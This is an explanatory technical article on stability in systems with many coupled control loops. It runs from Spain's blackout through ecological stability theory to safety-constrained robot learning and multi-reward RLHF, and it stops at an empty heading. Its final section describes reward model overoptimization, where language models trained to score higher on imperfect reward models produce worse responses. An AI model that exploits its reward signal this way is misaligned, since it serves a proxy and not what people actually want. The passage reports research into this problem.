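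The panel's findings support parts of each account, but its mandate didn't include assigning liability. That is the job of Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, which opened proceedings in April 2026. The three cases it classed as very serious involve Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the nuclear operator ANAT and the power company Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The first proposed fines, in December 2026, are for minor infringements and can't exceed €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

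### Changes since the blackout

On 12 June 2025 Spain revised its rules so that renewable plants could help control voltage. Red Eléctrica began authorizing them to do so in October, and further rules on voltage followed in 2026. The panel's voluntary recommendations go further, with automatic switching of reactors, smoother changes in plant output, and the narrower European range of 380 to 420 kV. The panel also wants grid operators to check protective relay settings and monitor oscillations more closely.

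Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica has relied much more on gas plants to keep the grid stable. In November 2026 the CNMC cut its incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, citing the sharp increase in gas use and the operator's forecasting errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

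## How stability changes as the number of coupled variables grows

Spain's grid operator had to regulate three quantities, which can have up to six one-way couplings because each can affect the other two. Ten quantities can have 90 couplings, and a hundred can have 9,900. Each new quantity needs only one more control loop, but it may interact with every existing quantity. By the 1940s, cyberneticians, who studied regulation in animals and machines, were asking how a system with so many interactions could keep itself stable.

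### A machine that rewires itself

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House Hospital in England, completed a machine called the homeostat in March 1948. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit had to keep a pivoting magnet near the centre of its range. The magnet's angle controlled an electric current through a contact that dipped into a trough of water. The current ran to coils in the other three units and turned their magnets, so every unit disturbed all the others. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain* counts 32 parameters an operator could set by hand, including the strength and sign of each connection.

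With some settings, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, but with others they swung more and more widely or ran to the end of their range. Ashby added a second, slower feedback loop for these unstable cases. When a magnet strayed too far, a stepping switch in its unit replaced some of the connections with ones Ashby had chosen at random. The switch kept moving until the magnets stayed within bounds. Ashby called this ability ultrastability. Di Paolo (2006) explains that ultrastability suits organisms that face frequent small disturbances and occasional lasting changes in their surroundings.

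Strix Research describes an experiment with three units in a ring. A push on the first magnet travelled through the second and third units and came back reversed, so it opposed the original movement. When the operator reversed one of the connections, the push came back in the same direction, and the magnets moved further and further from their resting positions. A switch controlling a different connection then stepped through its settings until the ring was stable again, without any information about which connection had changed.

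### Why the search takes so long

Each switch had 25 positions, so the four units had 390,625 possible combinations. A fifth unit would have raised the number to almost 10 million. If a fraction p of the combinations are stable and each trial is an independent draw, the machine needs 1/p trials on average to find a stable one.

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) argues that ultrastability alone can't explain how a brain adapts, because its trial-and-error search takes too long in a large system. Suppose that 20 variables each have an even chance of succeeding in any trial. If all 20 must succeed in the same trial, the search takes about a million trials on average. If the machine can settle them one at a time, it takes 40. If all of them search at once and each keeps its setting when it succeeds, it takes about six.

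The two shorter searches work only if a variable that has reached its correct value keeps it while the others are still changing. In a fully joined system, every variable affects every other, so the next change can move that variable off its correct value. *A few “gems” from #WR_Ashby* quotes Ashby's conclusion that for adaptations to accumulate, "the system must not be fully joined".

Ashby's solution was to build the system from ultrastable parts with limited connections between them. He also relied on part-functions, his term for variables that stay constant for a while and then change. While such a variable is constant, it passes no disturbance on, so it temporarily separates the parts on either side of it. But the agent can't always choose how its surroundings are connected. In *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter of the book's second edition, Ashby distinguishes environments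 whose parts affect one another strongly from those whose parts interact only a little. He covers the first kind briefly and concentrates on the second.

### Gardner and Ashby's random systems

Ashby's student Mark Gardner measured how quickly stable systems become rare. In *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (Gardner, 1968), each variable changes at a rate that depends on its own value and on the others:

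dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

Gardner drew each variable's effect on itself from between −1 and −0.1, so that every variable alone would return to zero. He drew the couplings from between −1 and 1, set a varying share of them to zero, and tested whether each system was stable. With no couplings set to zero, he found:

| Variables | Systems tested | Share stable | Average random trials to find a stable one |
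|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 152 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 49 | 33% | 3 |
| 5 | 36 | 25% | 4 |
| 6 | 54 | 6% | 18 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the share of systems that were stable. The samples are small, and only three of the six-variable systems were stable, but stability clearly falls as the number of variables grows. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) found in *On the synthesis of general systems* that the probability of stability falls exponentially with the number of variables, so the average length of a random search grows exponentially.

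Removing couplings restored stability. To make three in four systems stable, Gardner had to set about 37% of the couplings to zero with three variables, 74% with six and 83% with ten. The shift from unstable to stable was also more abrupt in larger systems. With ten variables, systems went from almost never stable to almost always stable as the share of couplings set to zero rose past about 85%.

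Gardner and Ashby studied systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables in a 1970 paper in *Nature*. They introduced the term connectance for the share of possible couplings that are present, and suggested that large systems suddenly become unstable at a critical connectance. Cosentino's *Connectance and Stability in Systems with a Large Number of Degrees of Freedom* recounts that Daniels and Mackay repeated the calculation in 1974 and also found that stability fell as connectance rose, but that more systems were stable and the transition was gradual. A later study traced the discrepancy to numerical errors in the original calculation, and Cosentino's simulations agree with Daniels and Mackay. The sharp threshold was therefore poorly supported for such small systems, though it does appear in much larger ones.

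### May's condition

In 1972, the ecologist Robert May calculated the stability threshold for large systems. His variables were the populations of S interacting species. Without coupling, each population's departure from equilibrium decays at a rate of 1. Each possible coupling is present with probability C, called the connectance, and the strengths of those present are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s.

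The system obeys dx/dt = (B − I)x, where B is the matrix of couplings and the identity matrix I represents the self-damping. Subtracting I lowers each eigenvalue of B by 1, so the system is stable if every eigenvalue of B has a real part below 1.

To estimate the size of the eigenvalues, suppose that B acts on a disturbance x of length |x|. Each component of Bx is a sum of S terms. The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so on average only their squares add up:

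average of (Bx)ᵢ² = C · s² · (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_S²) = C · s² · |x|²

Bx has S such components, so its squared length averages S · C · s² · |x|². The matrix therefore stretches a typical disturbance by a factor of s√(SC). Applying B repeatedly stretches the disturbance by about the same factor each time, and in the long run this factor equals the size of B's largest eigenvalue. May used an argument of this type, which he adapted from the physicist Eugene Wigner. In a large random matrix, the eigenvalues fill a disc of this radius around zero in the complex plane, so some of them have a real part almost equal to the radius. The system is therefore almost certainly stable if

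s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if s√(SC) is greater than 1.

For example, if s = 0.2 and C = 0.25, the limit is S = 1/(0.2² × 0.25) = 100 variables. Recovery slows well before that point, because the slowest pattern of disturbance dies away at a rate of 1 − s√(SC). With 25 variables, this rate is half that of a single variable recovering alone, and with 81 it is a tenth.

The product SC is roughly the number of other variables that directly affect each one. In the example, each variable can have up to about 25 incoming couplings, however large the system is. May concluded that species with many links should have weak ones, and that strong links should be few. He also found that arranging couplings in blocks can help. Using Gardner and Ashby's figures, he estimated that a 12-species system with a connectance of 15% is almost never stable, but that three separate groups of four species,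 each with a connectance of 45%, are all stable at once 35% of the time. Both arrangements have the same SC, so the condition for large systems doesn't distinguish between them. The blocks are stable more often because the threshold is more gradual in small systems.

### The signs of the couplings

May chose the two couplings within each pair of species independently, but in nature they are often related. A predator benefits from its prey, which suffers from the predator, so their couplings have opposite signs. Two competitors harm each other, and two cooperating species help each other, so theirs have the same sign. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, derived separate conditions for these cases:

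- Same signs within each pair: s√(SC) · (1 + ρ) < 1
- Opposite signs within each pair: s√(SC) · (1 − ρ) < 1

ρ is the squared average coupling size divided by s². It is 1 if all couplings are equally strong and about 0.64 if their strengths follow a normal distribution.

If all couplings are equally strong and the two in each pair have the same sign, the matrix is symmetric, and the limit in the example falls from 100 variables to 25. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so the system can't oscillate, but disturbances can still grow without bound. A rise in one variable returns to it through the other as a further rise. With opposite signs, the effect returns as a correction. This raises the limit to about 757 if the strengths follow a normal distribution, and removes it if they are equal.

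That advantage depends on corrections arriving promptly. May's variables respond to one another without delay, unlike the two valve loops that were stable alone and unstable together. Giving every variable an integral controller and a valve lag, with the gain and lag used there (kT = 0.5), changes the limits for s = 0.2 and C = 0.25:

| Signs within each pair | Equal strengths, no lag | Normal strengths, no lag | Equal strengths, with lag | Normal strengths, with lag |
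|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same | 25 | 37 | 25 | 37 |
| Opposite | No limit | 757 | 50 | 72 |

With the lag, systems with opposite signs become unstable at a smaller size than those with independent signs. Lower gains would raise the size limit for systems with opposite signs again but would not change the limit for those with matching signs.

In all these cases the couplings average zero, so many of their effects cancel. If every coupling is positive, the effects add up instead, and Allesina and Tang's condition for cooperating species gives a limit of about 26 variables. Their condition for competitors, where every coupling is negative, gives about 44. But negative couplings don't always limit the system's size. Cosentino shows that if every variable affects every other by the same negative amount b, the system is stable at any size as long as b is weaker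 than the self-damping. If b is positive, the self-damping has to be more than S − 1 times as strong as b, where S is the number of variables.

### Systems that are not random

Evolution and engineers don't assemble systems at random. Cosentino notes that May said in 1999 that real ecosystems have much more structure than his model. According to URJC, a university in Madrid, the *Nature Physics* paper *Emerging stability in complex dynamic networks* found that large networks can be stable if they are diverse enough. Members of a random network all have roughly the same number of links. In real networks the number varies more, and the study found that this variation improves stability.

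But structure doesn't always make a system more stable. Allesina and Tang simulated predator–prey systems with a connectance of 0.1 and self-damping four times the spread of the couplings. Systems without further structure were usually stable up to about 1,200 species. Arranging the links according to the niche model, a realistic model of food webs, lowered the limit to 461. For cooperating species, a nested arrangement, in which specialists interact with a subset of the generalists' partners, lowered it from 41 to 28. In *Core-halo instability in dynamical systems*, Lloyd (2013) proves that adding interactions eventually makes a system highly oscillatory, unstable or both, whether or not the interactions have structure. This happens once the interactions between subsystems overwhelm the processes that stabilize each one internally.

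Selection can favour stability. The homeostat discards unstable wirings until it finds a stable one, and Ashby thought that brains select behaviour in a similar way. Results about random systems are therefore weaker evidence about systems that have survived selection, but selection doesn't make stable systems easier to find. If only one wiring in a million is stable, a random search needs about a million trials, unless it can keep partial successes. Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* criticizes Ashby's claim that every isolated system governed by fixed laws moves towards equilibrium, because some chaotic systems never settle.

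Designers can guarantee stability, whatever the signs and arrangement of the couplings, by making each variable's self-damping stronger than all the couplings that act on it combined. This condition, called diagonal dominance, is hard to meet in large systems. With s = 0.2, C = 0.25 and normally distributed strengths, the average variable no longer meets it beyond about 26 variables, although a typical random system is stable up to 100. In Cosentino's simulations too, many stable systems fail to meet the condition.

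### Large disturbances and unreachable targets

May's condition applies to small disturbances near an equilibrium, where the equations are approximately linear. Larger disturbances can behave differently. An unstable system may end up in a bounded oscillation instead of collapsing. A system that meets May's condition may still amplify a disturbance for a while before the disturbance dies away, and Duan, Nishikawa and colleagues (2022) warn in *Network structural origin of instabilities in large complex systems* that this growth often triggers nonlinear instability. They find the tendency widespread in real networks with one-way links.

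There is less evidence on how connectance affects strongly nonlinear systems. Cosentino describes a 1978 experiment by Froeschlé on 15 coupled systems without damping. The region of regular motion stayed about the same size as the number of couplings increased, then disappeared when the number was higher still. In a separate model of a chain of particles joined by nonlinear springs, extra couplings had no relevant effect on how chaotic a given trajectory was.

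The condition also assumes that an equilibrium exists. In ecology, a feasible equilibrium is one in which every species has a positive population. For a regulator, all the setpoints must be reachable at once within the limits of its equipment. The heater and cooler with crossed setpoints could not both reach their setpoints, so no amount of damping could have helped. *The Google matrix controls the stability of structured ecological and biological networks* (Stone, 2016) extends May's method to networks of competition and cooperation and identifies the conditions under which they are both feasible and stable.

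### An agent with more and more targets

An agent with a separate control loop for each target resembles May's model if correcting one target disturbs others. Making every correction gentler doesn't raise May's limit, because it weakens the self-damping and the couplings in the same proportion. The agent may cope with each new target while moving closer to the limit. The warning sign would be slower and slower recovery from small disturbances.

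May's limit applies only if the strength and connectance of the couplings do not fall much as the number of targets grows. If each target affects only a fixed number of others, SC stays constant and the number of targets has no limit. There is also no limit if the couplings weaken in proportion to 1/√S or faster. *Stability of large complex systems* (2009) reports that, under reasonable assumptions about how coupling strength changes with size, larger systems recover better from disturbances but tolerate changes in their own parameters less well. To know whether an agent faces May's limit, the designer would therefore have to measure how its targets interact as new ones are added.

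May's limit also assumes that the couplings don't come from a common objective. If an agent follows the gradient of a single reward made up of squared errors, like the shower agent's, its couplings are symmetric. The limit of 25 doesn't apply to it, because each extra squared error makes the peak of the reward steeper in some directions and flatter in none. With small enough steps and no delay, the agent settles however many targets it has, though it may compromise between them instead of meeting each one. Lagrange multipliers change this, because the couplings between each penalty weight and the violation it responds to have opposite signs, and a delay can make such a pair unstable.

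## Robots trained under several safety limits

An agent with a single fixed reward may compromise between its targets, but a robot should not break a safety limit to earn more reward. Designers therefore often let penalty weights change during training until the robot meets every limit. Each adjustable weight adds a control loop. One such loop can oscillate by itself, and several are coupled because they all act on the same policy.

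### One multiplier for each limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and one or more costs at each step. A walking robot might earn reward for approaching a goal and incur a cost of 1 whenever it touches a hazard. The designer sets a limit on each cost, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximize J_R, subject to Jᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here J_R is the expected total reward, Jᵢ is the expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is its limit. Because the limits apply to expected totals, a robot with a limit of 50 may still incur a cost of 100 in one episode and none in the next.

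The usual method replaces this problem with a single objective, J_R − Σ λᵢ(Jᵢ − dᵢ), in which each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier λᵢ. After each batch of experience, the algorithm improves the policy and then adjusts every multiplier:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + K_I · (Jᵢ − dᵢ))

The multiplier rises while the cost is over its limit and falls while the cost is under it. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for raising the cost. If a cost stays well under its limit, its multiplier falls to zero and that control loop switches off.

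### The multiplier as an integral controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that this update is integral control. The limit is the setpoint, the violation is the error, and K_I is the integral gain. If training settles with a positive multiplier, the cost must be exactly at its limit.

The multiplier also has the usual weakness of integral action, which is that it lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the multiplier doesn't reach its lowest point until the cost has climbed back. Stooke and colleagues show this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training.

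Their analysis starts from an equation that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Let x be the policy's adjustable numbers, f the reward with its sign reversed, and g the violation of a limit that the policy must meet exactly. If x follows the gradient and the multiplier has an integral gain of α, then

x″ + A·x′ + α·g·∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the matrix A provides the damping. A contains only the curvature of the reward and the cost, so training has little damping where both are nearly flat. The integral gain appears only in the spring term, so raising it stiffens the spring without adding damping.

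Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term to the multiplier, with gain β. The damping matrix becomes

A + β·∇g∇gᵀ

The new part resists motion along ∇g, the direction in which the cost changes fastest, even where there is no curvature. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is increasing, before the cost reaches the limit.

A quadratic penalty on the violation has a similar effect. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) later showed that proportional-integral control of a multiplier is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a multiplier with such a penalty. The equivalence holds for the simple one-step gradient updates common in deep learning. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports that ordinary momentum, which carries part of each update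 into the next, is not enough to fix the multiplier's behaviour.

### What the extra terms achieved

The 2020 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals, often with hazards in the way. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. On one of the harder tasks, raising the integral gain alone made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the robot earned less reward. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations fell to the level of the noise for integral gains above 10⁻⁴, and the reward stayed fairly high up to about 10⁻¹.

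High integral gain steadied the cost but made the multiplier λ swing, which reduced the reward. The algorithm gave the cost gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the reward gradient the rest. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, this weight kept jumping between its extremes, so some updates used almost none of the reward gradient and others almost none of the cost gradient. Proportional control kept the weight fairly steady, which let the robot learn from the reward at every update. Adding derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

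Later comparisons are less favourable to the PID method. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) tested 12 algorithms on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. When a point robot had to reach goals, the PID method earned a return of 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary multiplier, and both kept costs near or below the limit. On a running task, the PID method earned the higher return, 2,798 against 1,841. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, warns that too much proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate and too much derivative gain makes it overreact to noise.

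Windup is a problem here too, because the accumulated violation grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running sum with a weighted average of recent violations. This prevents windup, but the average is not true integral action, so a robot that needs a lasting penalty will settle slightly over its limit.

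### Two overlapping limits

Stooke and colleagues treated all hazards as a single cost. A simplified model shows what can change when there are several costs. In this model, every limit is active and the reward and cost gradients stay constant, so curvature adds no damping. Cost i exceeds its limit by cᵢ and has gradient gᵢ. The overlaps between gradients, Gᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ, form the matrix G.

The policy moves along the reward gradient minus each cost gradient times its multiplier. Lowering cost j therefore changes cost i in proportion to Gᵢⱼ. If b is the constant rate at which the pursuit of reward pushes the costs up, then

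c′ = b − Gλ

Each multiplier has an integral gain p and a proportional gain q, so λ′ = pc + qc′. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

c″ + qGc′ + pGc = 0

G now has the role that the gain matrix had for the two valves. Along a direction with eigenvalue m, the violation obeys z″ + qmz′ + pmz = 0, which has a damping ratio of

ζ = q√m / (2√p)

The eigenvalues of an overlap matrix can't be negative, so these loops can't drive each other into a steady runaway. The system also stays stable when some limits become inactive and their loops drop out. But the damping can become very weak.

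With one limit and a gradient of length 1, m is 1. Suppose the designer tunes the gains on this case to a damping ratio of 0.7, then adds a second limit whose gradient also has length 1 and overlaps the first by 0.99. The eigenvalues of G are then 1.99 and 0.01. The damping ratio rises to 0.99 in the strong direction, where both costs are too high or too low together. It falls to 0.07 in the weak direction, where one cost is too high while the other is too low, so each swing there is about 64% as large as the last. Each limit has a relative gain of about 50, higher than the distillation column's 35.

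Retuning helps less than the formula suggests, because training moves in discrete steps. The table assumes that the policy moves by one unit of the combined gradient at each update:

| Integral gain p | Proportional gain q | Damping ratio in the weak direction | Result with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.07 | Swings last for more than 1,000 updates |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.7 | The strong direction becomes unstable |
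| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.7 | Few swings, but slow correction in both directions |

In the second row, corrections in the strong direction overshoot by more at every update. For this pair of limits, q has to stay below about 1. In the third row, the swings disappear, but an error in the weak direction still takes about 1,400 updates to shrink by a factor of e, no less than in the first row. In the strong direction, correcting a persistent push from the reward now takes about as long. For comparison, the longest runs that Stooke and colleagues describe had roughly 2,900 updates.

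If the overlap is −0.99 instead, the two directions swap roles. The weak direction is then the one in which both costs are too high at once, which is the case that matters most for safety. When both multipliers are 1, the two cost gradients nearly cancel, and their sum has a length of only 0.14.

A small eigenvalue can also come from the choice of units. A cost whose gradient is a tenth as long as the others has m = 0.01 even if that gradient overlaps with none of them. Rescaling can correct this. Stooke and colleagues scale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which made training almost independent of the reward's units. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts only when the limit is violated, and divide it by the squared length of the cost gradient. On their navigation tasks with a single limit, this gave the highest return of any method that stayed within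 the limit.

Rescaling doesn't remove the overlap between corrections, however. *CSPO* extends its rule to several limits by correcting each one independently, and leaves further work on that case to future research. Suppose two nearly parallel limits are equally violated and each correction is set to remove 85% of its limit's violation, the value the study used for locomotion. Each correction also lowers the other cost, so the combined target is 169% of each violation.

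### How hard the gains are to tune

In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested PID multipliers on coupled limits. A simulated ball had to roll around a circle while staying inside a boundary, below a maximum speed and above a minimum speed. They tried 30 combinations of gains, with integral gains from 10⁻⁴ to 1, and ran each combination five times. Only integral gains in a narrow range around 10⁻³ held the constraint costs fairly steady at their limits.

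This fits the simplified model, especially since the two speed limits pull the policy in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence because the experiment varied the gains and not the overlap. Each curve also averages over all values of the other two gains, so a few bad combinations could make a good integral gain look poor. The update rule printed in the paper adds the controller's output to the previous multiplier, which would accumulate the violation twice and make oscillation more likely. Lim and Yoo say they left the earlier authors' multiplier code unchanged, so this may only be a matter of notation.

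The tested algorithm already included gradient shaping, which adjusts the cost gradients to reduce cancellation and overlap, but the multipliers were still not easy to tune.

Another approach is to make each controller less sensitive to its gains. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. It also uses an observer, which keeps a running estimate of everything else that affects the cost, to help set the multiplier. The method reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89% compared with earlier methods.

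The new update is still a PID rule, but its setpoint moves and the observer's gain contributes to all three terms. By design, the moving setpoint allows some violation early in training, which may be unacceptable on a physical robot. The method is formulated for a single cost. With several costs, each controller would have to treat the other multipliers as outside disturbances, and the overlaps in G would remain.

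### LOCU's orthogonalized update

Lim and Yoo avoid the tuning problem by computing the multipliers afresh at each update. Their method, Löwdin-Orthogonalized Constraint Updates (LOCU), first replaces the overlapping gradients with perpendicular directions. It measures the size of an update by how much the robot's choice of actions changes, and not by how much the policy's internal numbers change. An update proceeds as follows:

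1. The algorithm estimates the gradients of the reward and every cost, and how far each cost is from its limit. It converts the gradients into natural gradients, which give the steepest change for a given change in behaviour.
2. It drops any limit that is too far away for the largest permitted step to reach, and any limit whose gradient is almost zero.
3. It groups cost gradients that are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The tightest or most violated limit represents each group in the next step.
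4. It forms the matrix O of overlaps between the reward gradient and the representative cost gradients. Multiplying the gradients by O^(−1/2) produces perpendicular directions of equal length.
5. In these new coordinates, the permitted steps form a ball. The algorithm looks for the step inside the ball that raises the reward most while keeping every remaining cost within its limit, according to a linear approximation.
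6. If the policy already violates some limits, the algorithm ignores the reward for that update. It looks for a step that lowers all the violated costs at once without pushing any other cost over its limit.
7. It converts the chosen step back into changes in the policy.

The fourth step uses a method that Per-Olov Löwdin published in 1950 for atomic wave functions. It treats all the directions alike, whereas the more familiar Gram–Schmidt method takes one direction at a time and removes its overlap with the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order. Order also matters in some older safe-learning algorithms, which correct the policy for one limit after another. Each correction can undo part of the last, as with the two shower controllers that took turns.

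For two unit gradients with an overlap of 0.99, the first new direction is 5.35 times the first gradient minus 4.65 times the second. These large opposing amounts, like the decoupler's moves in reflux and boilup, magnify errors in the estimated gradients. The inverse square root multiplies the weak direction by 10, whereas a full decoupler would multiply it by 100.

Grouping similar gradients gives further protection. Lim and Yoo tried grouping gradients whose normalized overlap was at least 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, so a pair at 0.99 would always share one direction. Both limits still apply to the final step, but the algorithm no longer searches for steps that separate the two costs. This resembles a predictive controller that ignores weak directions. Grouping doesn't fully solve the problem, because a gradient can be almost a combination of several others without being nearly parallel to any of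 them.

LOCU doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so no accumulated penalty can lag behind the cost. It also loses the guarantee that integral action provides. Its linear approximation can leave a cost slightly above its limit, by an amount that grows with the step size and the curvature.

### Returns, violations and computing time

Lim and Yoo compared LOCU with multiplier methods and with several algorithms, including SDAC, that solve for a constrained step directly. Most results are averages over five training runs.

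| Task | Number of limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, car and drone circling | 2 | LOCU met all limits and had the best return among compliant methods for the ball and drone |
| Ball with tighter limits | 3 | LOCU lost about 21% of its return and met all limits; the others lost 26–49%, with frequent violations |
| Ball with overlapping limits | Up to 9 | LOCU lost about 21% and met all limits; the others lost 13–32%, with frequent violations |
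| Two- and four-legged robots following speed commands | 3 | LOCU and SDAC had the best returns and met all limits |
| Two-legged robot avoiding hazards | 6 | SDAC put its largest weights on the wrong limits; LOCU performed best |
| The same robot with looser copies of each limit | 18 | LOCU kept its return and met all limits by the end of training |

Some competing methods lost less return than LOCU under overlapping limits, but they did so by violating limits. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the extra limits narrowed the permitted speeds from 60–100% of the maximum to 70–90%, and the ball earns more reward when it moves faster.

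The six-limit task gives the clearest evidence that ill-conditioning was the problem. The robot's tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits, while other costs had weak gradients and needed little correction. SDAC gave large weights to the limits that needed little correction and almost no weight to those that needed the most. A modern general-purpose solver had similar trouble with the full problem, although it flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate. The same solver came close to LOCU's results when it used LOCU's coordinates, so the gain came mainly from how LOCU set up the problem rather than from its solver.

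Orthogonalization accounted for only part of the improvement. Without it, training was slower, but the return eventually recovered. When Lim and Yoo also stopped dropping and grouping limits, some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's return. Under noise, Löwdin's method did slightly worse than Gram–Schmidt in its original order, but better than Gram–Schmidt in random or reverse order. All of them deteriorated badly at the highest noise level.

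LOCU has to compute a natural gradient for each limit, so adding limits lengthens training. Going from two limits to nine increased its training time from 17 to 25 minutes, while the time for a comparable multiplier method rose from about 16 to 17. In a parallel version, going from six limits to 15 added less than 30 seconds to a run of about ten minutes. Lim and Yoo have no proof that training as a whole converges.

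### A multiplier for every state

A limit on the total amount of unsafe behavior lets a robot be unsafe in some situations if it is safe enough in others. Some researchers therefore require safety in every state, which means infinitely many limits when states are continuous. A neural network can replace the infinite set of multipliers by taking the robot's state as input and outputting a penalty for that state.

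In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why using a network to set the penalty for each state makes oscillation worse. When the network learns a higher penalty near a hazard, it also raises the penalty in neighbouring safe states. When the policy changes and the robot stops visiting a dangerous state, the network may lose the penalty it learned there. Because one network sets all the penalties, the safety limits are coupled through the controller as well as through the policy.

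The proposed remedy, ALaM, uses a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation immediately, much as proportional action does. It also calculates a target value for each multiplier and trains the network to match these targets, because ordinary gradient updates to a network don't change its outputs by the intended amounts. ALaM updates the multipliers only once every 200 policy updates, so the policy has time to respond before the multipliers change again.

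On eight simulated tasks, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. A plain multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and a quadratic penalty, each with a single multiplier, damped some of the oscillation but often reduced the return. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but returned to ordinary gradient updates for the network, the oscillations grew again. ALaM's multipliers also made physical sense, because the area of high penalty around an obstacle grew as the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake.

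The method adds another network to train and a penalty strength to choose. The experiments relaxed the requirement of zero expected future cost to a tolerance of 0.1 to keep the robots from becoming too cautious. The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that the reward is a concave function of the policy, and that the costs are convex functions of it. Neural-network policies don't generally meet these conditions.

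## Language models trained on several rewards

Helpfulness has no exact measure, unlike a robot's collisions, which a simulator can count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models therefore collect human judgments of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then use reinforcement learning to change the language model so that its responses score higher.

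Most developers care about several qualities at once. They may use a composite reward model, which combines reward models for different aspects of quality, and add automatic checks of length, format or correctness. They can hold each reward at a chosen level, but this adds control loops to training and can make it oscillate. Alternatively, they can maximize the sum of the rewards. This rarely causes oscillation, but one reward can dominate the others, or the differences between responses can disappear from the training signal.

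### Rewards that help only up to a point

A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, so past a certain point, training a language model to score higher on it can make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended this work to composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They evaluated the results by averaging six other measures of text quality and diversity.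 When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose until what they call the proxy point, then fell.

The two rewards are correlated, which shifts their proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and its peak differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward separately. Training towards the joint peak worked better than training towards the separate points, or towards levels 10% higher or lower. Coupling affected how well controllers could reach given setpoints in the valve loops and the distillation column, and here it also changes what the setpoints should be.

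They then compared five ways of using the rewards, all based on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Method | What training does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximizes a fixed weighted sum and limits the drift from the original model | Below the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | Penalizes squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights | Below the two best methods |
| All-PPO | Maximizes the sum, with a ceiling on each reward | Respected the ceilings, but training was less stable |
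| μ-PPO | Stays close to the original model, with a floor under each reward | Second best; intent rose past its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stays close to the original model and holds each reward at its proxy point | Best by a small margin |

The last three methods use Lagrange multipliers. PPO-SAT has the same form as the shower agent's reward, and someone has to choose its weights in advance. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the fixed-weight methods the best weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had needed to find the proxy points. In training runs three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO with fixed weights.

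The evidence is limited to one small model and two rewards. No people rated the responses, and the researchers chose the six evaluation measures so that both rewards would show overoptimization.

They also tried finding the levels during a single run, using a nested loop like the ones in buildings. A slow search procedure proposed a pair of levels, ξ-PPO moved the rewards there, and the evaluation score determined the next proposal. This gave strong results with much less computation, but only when the search started near the original model's scores and each pair had a time limit of an eighth of the run. When the search started farther away, it proposed pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

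### Multipliers that stay high too long

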